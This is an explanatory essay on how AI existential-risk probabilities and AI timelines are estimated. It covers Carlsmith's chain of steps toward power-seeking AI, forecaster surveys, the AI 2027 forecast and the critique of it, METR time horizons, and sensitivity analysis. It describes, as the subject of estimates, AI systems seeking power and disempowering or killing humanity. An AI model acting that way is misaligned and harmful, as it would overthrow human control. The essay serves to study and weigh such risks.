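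Thorstad's total depends almost entirely on two numbers, 0.1% for step 3 and 0.5% for step 5. He wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose control permanently. Replacing both numbers with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total 32,000-fold, to 0.7%.

### Froolow's simulation

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued that multiplying the steps' probabilities into a single figure hides the most important feature of this disagreement. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, and 14 of the respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. The contest asked about the danger once advanced AI exists, so Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step and added a question to exclude deliberate misuse.

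Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation 5,000 times, choosing a random respondent for each step and using that person's answer. The average result was about 9.6%, but about half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives less weight to the few very high results. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

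The typical result is lower than the average because a high answer can't make up for a low one. If four steps are 60% and the fifth is 10%, their product is 1.3%, and the sixth step can't raise it even at 100%.

The method's weakness is that it combines different people's answers to different steps. If an optimist gives 30% for each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%, their products are 0.07% and 53%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the average drops to 4.7% and the median to 2%. Most of the simulated forecasters are then optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, although neither original person thinks that way.

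When readers raised this objection, Bates agreed that it was the most likely place for a serious flaw, and checked by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. This raised the average from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates considered the difference tolerable for an estimate that was already uncertain by a factor of ten.

Carlsmith's reviewers show the same pattern. Eight of them answered all six steps and gave no figure below 10%. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers together gives an average of 12.6%, but shuffling the answers to each step among the reviewers would reduce that average to 7.8%. The variance of the logarithm of the reviewers' products is 3.0, twice the 1.5 that the formula for independent factors would give. The sample is small, but reviewers who worried more about one step tended to worry more about others.

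The estimate also depends on which average is used. Suppose a box is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 49% risk of exploding when opened. Someone about to open it faces a 25% risk. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which would be a bad guide to whether to open the box. By the same reasoning, a decision-maker who takes Bates's simulation at face value should act on a figure nearer 9.6% than 1.6%. Bates thought either average was defensible and wanted readers to look at the whole spread. But the spread measures how much 42 people disagreed, and reading it as the chance of living in a safe or a dangerous world requires a further assumption.

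### Do long chains make disasters look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for how splitting an event into many steps can make it seem less likely than it is. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses a blogger of this fallacy, after he multiplied the probabilities of five steps and got 2.6%.

Part of the problem is that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If a bag is equally likely to hold six black balls or six white ones, the chance of drawing six black balls is one in two, because the first ball reveals the color of the rest. Someone who answers 50% for every draw gets one in 64. By step 5 of Carlsmith's chain, people have already ignored or mishandled the warnings, and the damage has reached $1 trillion. A forecaster who pictures today's institutions when answering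 step 5 will probably give too low a probability.

As with the two reactor pumps, treating linked failures as independent understates the risk. In an example from *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), the estimate rises from 6.25% to 9.4% when the layers of protection are no longer assumed to fail independently.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't get more than 11% from a ten-step chain, however strong the case for each step. Someone who puts a claim at 65%, then splits it into three parts and gives each 80%, has lowered it to 51% without learning anything. Carlsmith also describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe can happen by a route that the chain leaves out. For instance, developers might release dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of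 step 2.

Two reviewers noticed that their answers multiplied to a lower probability than they would otherwise have estimated. In a comment on the reviews, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised by how small his 0.4% was and would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his considered estimate was 65%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer with the highest estimate, merged the later steps and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

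Choosing moderate probabilities for each step can also make the future look dangerous, if the steps lead to safety instead of catastrophe. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), Lifland objects to asking how humanity might fail to avoid catastrophe. He would rather ask how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes four achievements and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the chance of reaching safety is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of not getting there.

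Defenders of low estimates can answer the complaint about missing routes by pointing out that a chain may also leave out ways to avoid catastrophe, since a failure at any necessary step would prevent it. Adding one overlooked safeguard that works half the time would halve Carlsmith's 5%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that lists of alternative routes to disaster have their own bias. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Few readers would object to 5% for each route, but if the true figure is 1%, the total is under 10%.

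Carlsmith replied, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate, because he was already used to the longer version and had tried to make his answers consistent.

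Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if they are accurate. Errors come from how people choose the numbers, and can make the result too high or too low. A forecaster can check for these errors by estimating the conclusion directly, then estimating it again through a chain of steps that lead to safety. If the answers differ as much as Kokotajlo's or Garfinkel's, at least one of the numbers should be reconsidered, although the comparison doesn't show which.

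### Asking for the answer directly

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps. They answered alone, then challenged one another online and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports medians of 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three steps, all higher than his own figures, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, all lower.

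The superforecasters' median probability that all six steps would happen was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the individual steps gives 0.2%. The bias that Yudkowsky described may explain some of this fivefold gap, but the two figures can differ even when every forecaster is consistent. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. He was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and he regarded step 6, which they put at 40% and he put at 95%, as largely a matter of ethics. Using their figure for that step alone would cut his overall estimate from 5.1% to 2.2%.

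Other groups have estimated the risk without dividing it into steps. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. This figure isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's, because extinction is a narrower outcome than his catastrophe and the deadline is 30 years later than his. Many of the tournament's specialists still disagreed with the superforecasters at the end. One participant later commented that their subgroup had barely argued, so the remaining disagreement may be weak evidence about whether argument can change minds.

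The institute then arranged a more intensive exchange among 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*. The skeptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The two figures average 12.6%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.8%.

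Lohn notes that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use. Carlsmith's argument is of this kind, so better estimates for its six steps wouldn't settle that disagreement. The concerned group also pointed to cases in which a more intelligent species drove a less intelligent one extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly.

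The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates like these are a poor basis for restricting what people may do. They say a government needs reasons it can explain to those its restrictions would burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as help for private decisions.

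### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that part of the disagreement comes from squeezing evidence and ignorance into one number. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three answers to the question of whether a star will come up:

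- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side of six certainly has one, so belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3.

For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C + I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C / (C + N)*. He uses an invented example to show that the skeptical and concerned groups could hold the same belief even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

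| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

Both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but would differ over how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different levels of belief as well. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

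Converting the evidence to a probability requires judgment. Lohn's formula gives 1/3 for the die because it ignores the hidden sides. Someone who gives each hidden side an even chance of having a star gets 2.5/6, or 42%. In the concerned group's row, the formula turns a tiny amount of evidence for the risk into a 25% probability because the evidence against it is only three times as large.

Combining experts' estimates requires more choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and plausibility is 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combinations, and the result depends on how the analyst treats those combinations. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales the others,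 which puts both belief and plausibility at 4.2%. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, so Lohn suggests a form of averaging instead for experts who have read the same articles. He acknowledges that having several rules that sometimes give strange results is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice.

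## The AI 2027 forecast and its assumed speed-up in progress

Carlsmith's chain of steps begins with a forecast of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tried to derive one by extending a trend in test results. Its scenario *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027, then speed up AI research until AI far exceeds human ability. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

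In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the scenario's five research supplements, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland is the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard University.

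### METR's time horizon

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, though the AI may need only minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then tried each task about eight times. For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

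*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the AI has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 0.86, the AI succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. In METR's data, an AI's 80% horizon is typically between a sixth and a quarter of its 50% horizon.

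The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, at that pace, AI takes about 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

The measure relies partly on judgment, since METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. The results also depend on whose working time counts. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Extending the seven-month trend, Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that this range left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would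 continue and whether their tasks resembled real work.

### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic started from the horizon of a recent AI model and projected when horizons would be long enough for a superhuman coder. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation with the inputs below, with their 80% intervals in parentheses.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | 15 minutes (no range) |
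| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |

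All lengths are in working time, so a year is about 2,000 hours. The simulation also added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release.

The starting horizon was METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The other inputs are judgment parameters, though some draw on data. The doubling time, for example, is a compromise between three measured trends: seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on a different set of programming tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the last trend was too steep, because the people who estimated the task lengths had probably underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

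The two authors' thresholds for the same superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. Lifland thought that a system able to do six-month projects fairly consistently could automate large coding projects. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects, and because METR's human testers were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that the human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

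Both authors required 80% reliability, partly because METR had published figures for it. If they had required only 50%, the starting horizon would have been about five times as long, which would have shortened the forecast by ten months at 4.5 months per doubling.

### How the faster curve reaches infinity

On an ordinary exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On the faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. If *T* is the first doubling time and *a* is the reduction, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

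*T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a*

As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches *T / a* but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the limit is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Shortly before then, it grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks.

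In June 2025, the physicist and blogger titotal wrote the forecast's horizon curve as an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, because the forecast described it only in words. For 2030, the equation gives a complex number, which cannot be a length of time. titotal accepted that a formula can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it fails later, but wanted strong evidence for choosing this one.

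The table below shows how much the reduction matters. It starts from 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and leaves out any speed-up from AI helping with research. At 167 working hours a month, Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 10 doublings away, and Lifland's threshold of 10 years is about 16.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Horizon becomes infinite | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
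|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | never | after 71 months | after 168 months |
| The same | never | after 45 months | after 73 months |
| 5% shorter | after 90 months | after 36 months | after 51 months |
| 10% shorter | after 45 months | after 29 months | after 37 months |
| 15% shorter | after 30 months | after 24 months | after 28 months |

On these assumptions, Lifland's threshold is reached before the end of 2027 only if the reduction is at least about 12%. The original simulation used exactly 10% in every run that followed the faster curve. The forecast gave reasons for expecting some acceleration, but not for choosing 10%. This judgment is easy to miss because it takes up one sentence in a table.

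### A disagreement that the curve hides

Lifland's threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's on the exponential curve, but only 8 months after it on the faster curve, because the last six doublings are so quick. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. Moving from the low end to the high end delays the result by 62 months on the exponential curve but by only 13 months on the faster one.

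Both authors reported a median of 2027 from this model, even though their thresholds for a superhuman coder differed 80-fold. That disagreement isn't visible from the medians alone. The assumed speed-up in progress is one reason their results were close, and it makes the threshold look less important than it would be if progress were steady.

The weight on the faster curve matters more. With Lifland's threshold and every other input at its central value, 45% of runs would take 37 months, and the median run would take 73. If the weight on the faster curve rose from 45% to 55%, the median would drop to 37 months. The real simulation also varied the other inputs, so its median moves gradually rather than jumping, but changing a probability chosen by intuition by ten points can still have a large effect.

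### The research speed-up and a coding error

AI 2027 also assumed that AI would speed up AI development. It applied this speed-up to every curve, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal considered the label misleading, and the authors later added a note to explain it.

In Lifland's central estimate, AI made progress in algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. The model had to fill in the values between. At the halfway point, the code gave

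*1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06*

Lifland had meant to apply the same rule to the part of each multiplier above 1, which gives

*1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87*

In the model, half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from growth in computing power, and AI sped up only the algorithms. With Lifland's central values, the mistaken formula in the code cuts the total time to about 52% of what it would be without AI's help, and the intended formula cuts it to about 65%. The 73 months needed to reach his threshold on the exponential curve would become 38 with the code's formula and 48 with the intended one.

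titotal exposed the problem by running the model backward. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI assistance was 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project replied at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Lifland took responsibility for the error and acknowledged that the same test would have revealed it before publication. Correcting it moved his median by about nine months.

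### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. titotal used this to show how little the faster curve depends on what AI can do now.

Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. On the exponential curve, these add more than 13 years. On the faster curve, the whole geometric series of doubling times fits within 45 months, so the extra doublings delay Lifland's threshold by only 8 months, from 37 to 45.

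Lifland's team replied that the test changes the starting horizon but wrongly keeps the doubling time the same. If each doubling is easier than the last, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Extending the faster curve backward from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the climb from there to 15 minutes takes about 160 years. This is a good answer to the test, and it means that anyone who changes the starting horizon also has to reconsider the doubling time, but it isn't evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

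titotal also objected that the 15 minutes had no range. That omission turned out to matter little. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a March 2026 estimate by METR of about 20 minutes for the same AI model. Starting at 20 minutes would bring the thresholds forward by less than two months on the exponential curve, and by less than one on the faster curve if the doubling time stayed the same. The uncertainty about the doubling time is far more important. Across the authors' range of 2.5 to 9 months, the time to Lifland's threshold runs from 41 to 147 months on the exponential curve and from 21 to 74 on the faster one.

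Lifland gave the reduction a range in a May 2025 update, and this also had little effect, moving his median by one month. A range that extends in both directions mostly spreads out the results, so it cannot show whether 10% was a sensible center.

### Curves that fit the same data

METR's measurements were not enough to determine which curve was right. In titotal's analysis, two curves with three adjustable parameters each fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well. The faster one was the AI 2027 forecast's curve, with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, not far from the forecast's own values. It gives an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other curve accelerates more gently and gives a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

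titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. They reach Jurkovic's threshold at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, or never, and Lifland's from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorsed none of them. Lifland's team agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog.

Later measurements are of limited help because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, while Jurkovic's threshold is about 8 times as long and Lifland's is almost 700 times as long. METR also excludes AI models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

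Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from it how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings become harder at around 30 minutes, contrary to the faster curve's assumption that they become easier. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth that METR observed, but they see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

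### The arguments for faster growth

The data could not settle which curve was right, so the case for the faster one rested mainly on reasoning about long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that a person who can do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month project, but that going from one-day to two-day projects takes more. Elsewhere, *AI 2027* guesses that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess matches a 10% reduction with each doubling.

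titotal doubted the guess. An amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job may need someone with years of experience. AI models also learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

Another argument concerns AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. If such a system succeeds more than 80% of the time however long the task is, its 80% horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point for AI to get there in a finite time. Kwa and colleagues also mention that a future AI could technically have an infinite horizon. But even a very capable system's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, and its horizon would then stay finite. The argument also doesn't show when the acceleration would begin or how strong it would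 be.

titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, and originally wrote that an AI with a thousand-year horizon would be superintelligent. A correction in the post withdraws this, because some existing software already represents a thousand person-years of work.

The authors had also cited the faster growth since 2024, but they later agreed that it was weak evidence for their curve, since it could be a temporary jump or a new steady rate. They had also pointed out that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them, but they withdrew this argument after titotal showed that it would make recent progress look faster than it was.

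In their December reply, Lifland's team conceded that their original thinking on the curve was "underdeveloped", but said they should have given it more than 45%. Lifland also estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons before checking what his estimates implied for the equation. Judging by those estimates, the equation seems to speed up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the equation because he had found no better curve that was equally simple.

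### A benchmark fit that the simulation did not use

Lifland put more weight on a second model, which began with RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. The authors estimated when AI would score 1.5 on it, roughly the level they expected from the best human experts given eight hours per task. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

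Such a curve eventually levels off, but data from its early part give little indication of where. Lifland's team therefore chose a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. titotal replied that every ceiling the team tried was above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the best fit implied that AI had already almost reached its maximum score. titotal didn't believe this result, but offered it as evidence that the data could not determine the ceiling. Lifland's team argued that choosing a ceiling was reasonable because human scores and METR's estimates gave some idea of what was achievable.

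titotal then found that the simulation didn't use the fit at all. The code contained date ranges that the forecasters had entered: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused the authors of a falsehood for leaving these ranges out of their text. They had in fact included them in a table, and titotal apologized, while maintaining that the text gave the impression that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland's team added a sentence explaining that the fit had only informed their forecasts. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step had little point and attributed it partly to a lack of time.

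After RE-Bench, the model adds the time needed to overcome obstacles such as large codebases, vague instructions and high costs. Excluding the time horizon, which the model simulates separately, the central estimates for these obstacles add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for forecasters at FutureSearch, all at the 2024 rate of progress. The second model therefore replaces some dependence on the faster curve with a longer list of judgments.

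### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for useful criticism, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems they had raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called this a substantial change but a normal one for a young field, and argued that a 30% chance was still serious.

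They also apologized for a graph on the *AI 2027* website. Its curve had not been produced by the simulation, and each doubling on it was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, instead of the 10% in the model. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two members of the project, had shared versions of this graph to show that new test results were consistent with the forecast. In the reply, the team said that the curve also contained a coding error and that it was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for the forecast if the graph had shown a typical run.

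titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a "shoddy" model that looked like rigorous research. Lifland's team answered that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone who is considering law school, for instance, takes a position on how soon AI will transform the job market, whether or not they put a number on it. The team argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, and that theirs was still among the best available. Publishing the code had also let critics find its mistakes. titotal preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and the team agreed, provided that those plans allow for AI arriving soon.

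*The practical value of flawed models* took a position between them. Its writer had independently found the faster curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still defended the practical use of imperfect models and thought titotal was too confident about the philosophical conclusions. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi praised titotal's work as the kind of criticism that makes models less wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of Zvi's post, a commenter noted that a footnote on the scenario's front page had, from the start, given 2027 as roughly the authors' most likely year, with their medians somewhat later.

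That footnote concerned the date, not how much of the calculation rested on opinion. Since December 2025 the timelines forecast has carried a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The AI Futures Project's new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

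## Two later AI timeline models, and what sensitivity analysis shows

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 timelines forecast in December 2025, has 33 parameters. Its developers at the AI Futures Project write that only some values come from data and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Six weeks later, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time horizon paper, published a model with eight parameters. The two models give similar dates but depend on different judgments.

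The larger model first predicts when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI that could replace its entire coding staff. It extends METR's time horizon trend to the length the forecasters guess such an AI would need. It then allows for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and time horizons growing faster than exponentially. Later stages cover "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and what happens once AI does all the research. Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and research taste, and predicts when AI could do 99% of AI research work.

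### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa sets out the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It measures AI by effective compute, which is computing power (*C*) multiplied by the efficiency of software (*S*). The first equation gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

*f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)*

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises after that. For the share to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 at one end of Kwa's range for *v* and 67 at the other. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

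The second equation gives the speed of software progress:

*growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β*

*L* is the number of human researchers. They work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labor and computing power help. The exponent *β* sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If *β* is 0.5, a company that doubles its research effort makes progress twice as fast at first, but its pace returns to the original rate once its software is four times as efficient.

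| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty exponent, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labor's share, *α* / (*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Growth in human labor | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
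| Growth in computing power | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then gradually slower |

Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the project, calls these "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. No one can test the model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Changing one input at a time

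A Monte Carlo simulation of such a model gives a range of dates. Sensitivity analysis asks which inputs make the range wide. A simplified version of Kwa's model shows how. Suppose effective compute keeps growing at its initial rate, which is 5 × 2.6 = 13 times a year. Then the first equation alone gives the time until AI can do 99% of the tasks:

*years = (1/v) × [ln 99 + ln((1 − f) / f)] / ln(yearly growth)*

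Here *f* is the share in January 2026. With 1/*v* and *f* in the middle of Kwa's ranges, the answer is 5.7 years, or autumn 2031. The simplest test is to move one input to each end of its range and leave the others in the middle. Kwa gives no range for growth, so the range below comes from halving and doubling the figure for software.

| Input | Range | Years until 99% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
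| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 | 3.0 to 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 26 to 6.5 times | 4.5 to 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 50% to 25% | 5.1 to 6.3 | 1.2 |

A tornado chart shows these results as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. It is easy to read but understates the uncertainty. No bar goes below 3.0 years or above 8.4, but setting all three inputs to their fast ends gives 2.1 years, and setting all three to their slow ends gives 12.8.

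The bars don't show this because the inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Going from the fastest to the slowest automation adds 5.4 years when the other inputs are in the middle of their ranges, but 8.2 years when they are at their slow ends. Similarly, in the AI 2027 forecast, the threshold for a superhuman coder mattered far more on the exponential curve than on the faster one. One-at-a-time tests can even miss an input's effect completely. If a reactor overheats only when two pumps both fail, an analyst who switches off each pump while the other is running will see no effect from either.

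One-at-a-time tests cover a smaller share of the possible input combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, treat each input as one dimension of a cube. One-at-a-time tests all fall inside the largest ball that fits in that cube. The ball fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten. For a model with 33 inputs, testing a high and a low value of each input one at a time takes 66 runs, while testing every combination of those values takes about 8.6 billion.

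### Sobol indices

A global method varies all the inputs together. The best-known measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

*Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)*

*V* stands for variance, *E* for average, *y* for the output and *xᵢ* for one input. To find the index for the slowness of automation, 1/*v*, the analyst fixes it at one value, lets everything else vary, and records the average date. The analyst repeats this across the whole range of 1/*v*, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of the dates. If the inputs are independent, the index equals the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the input's true value.

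If every value in each range of the simplified model is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale for growth, the index is 70% for the slowness of automation (1/*v*), 24% for growth and 4% for the current share of automated tasks. Learning the true value of 1/*v* would reduce the standard deviation from about 1.9 years to 1.0, while learning the current share of automated tasks would barely reduce it.

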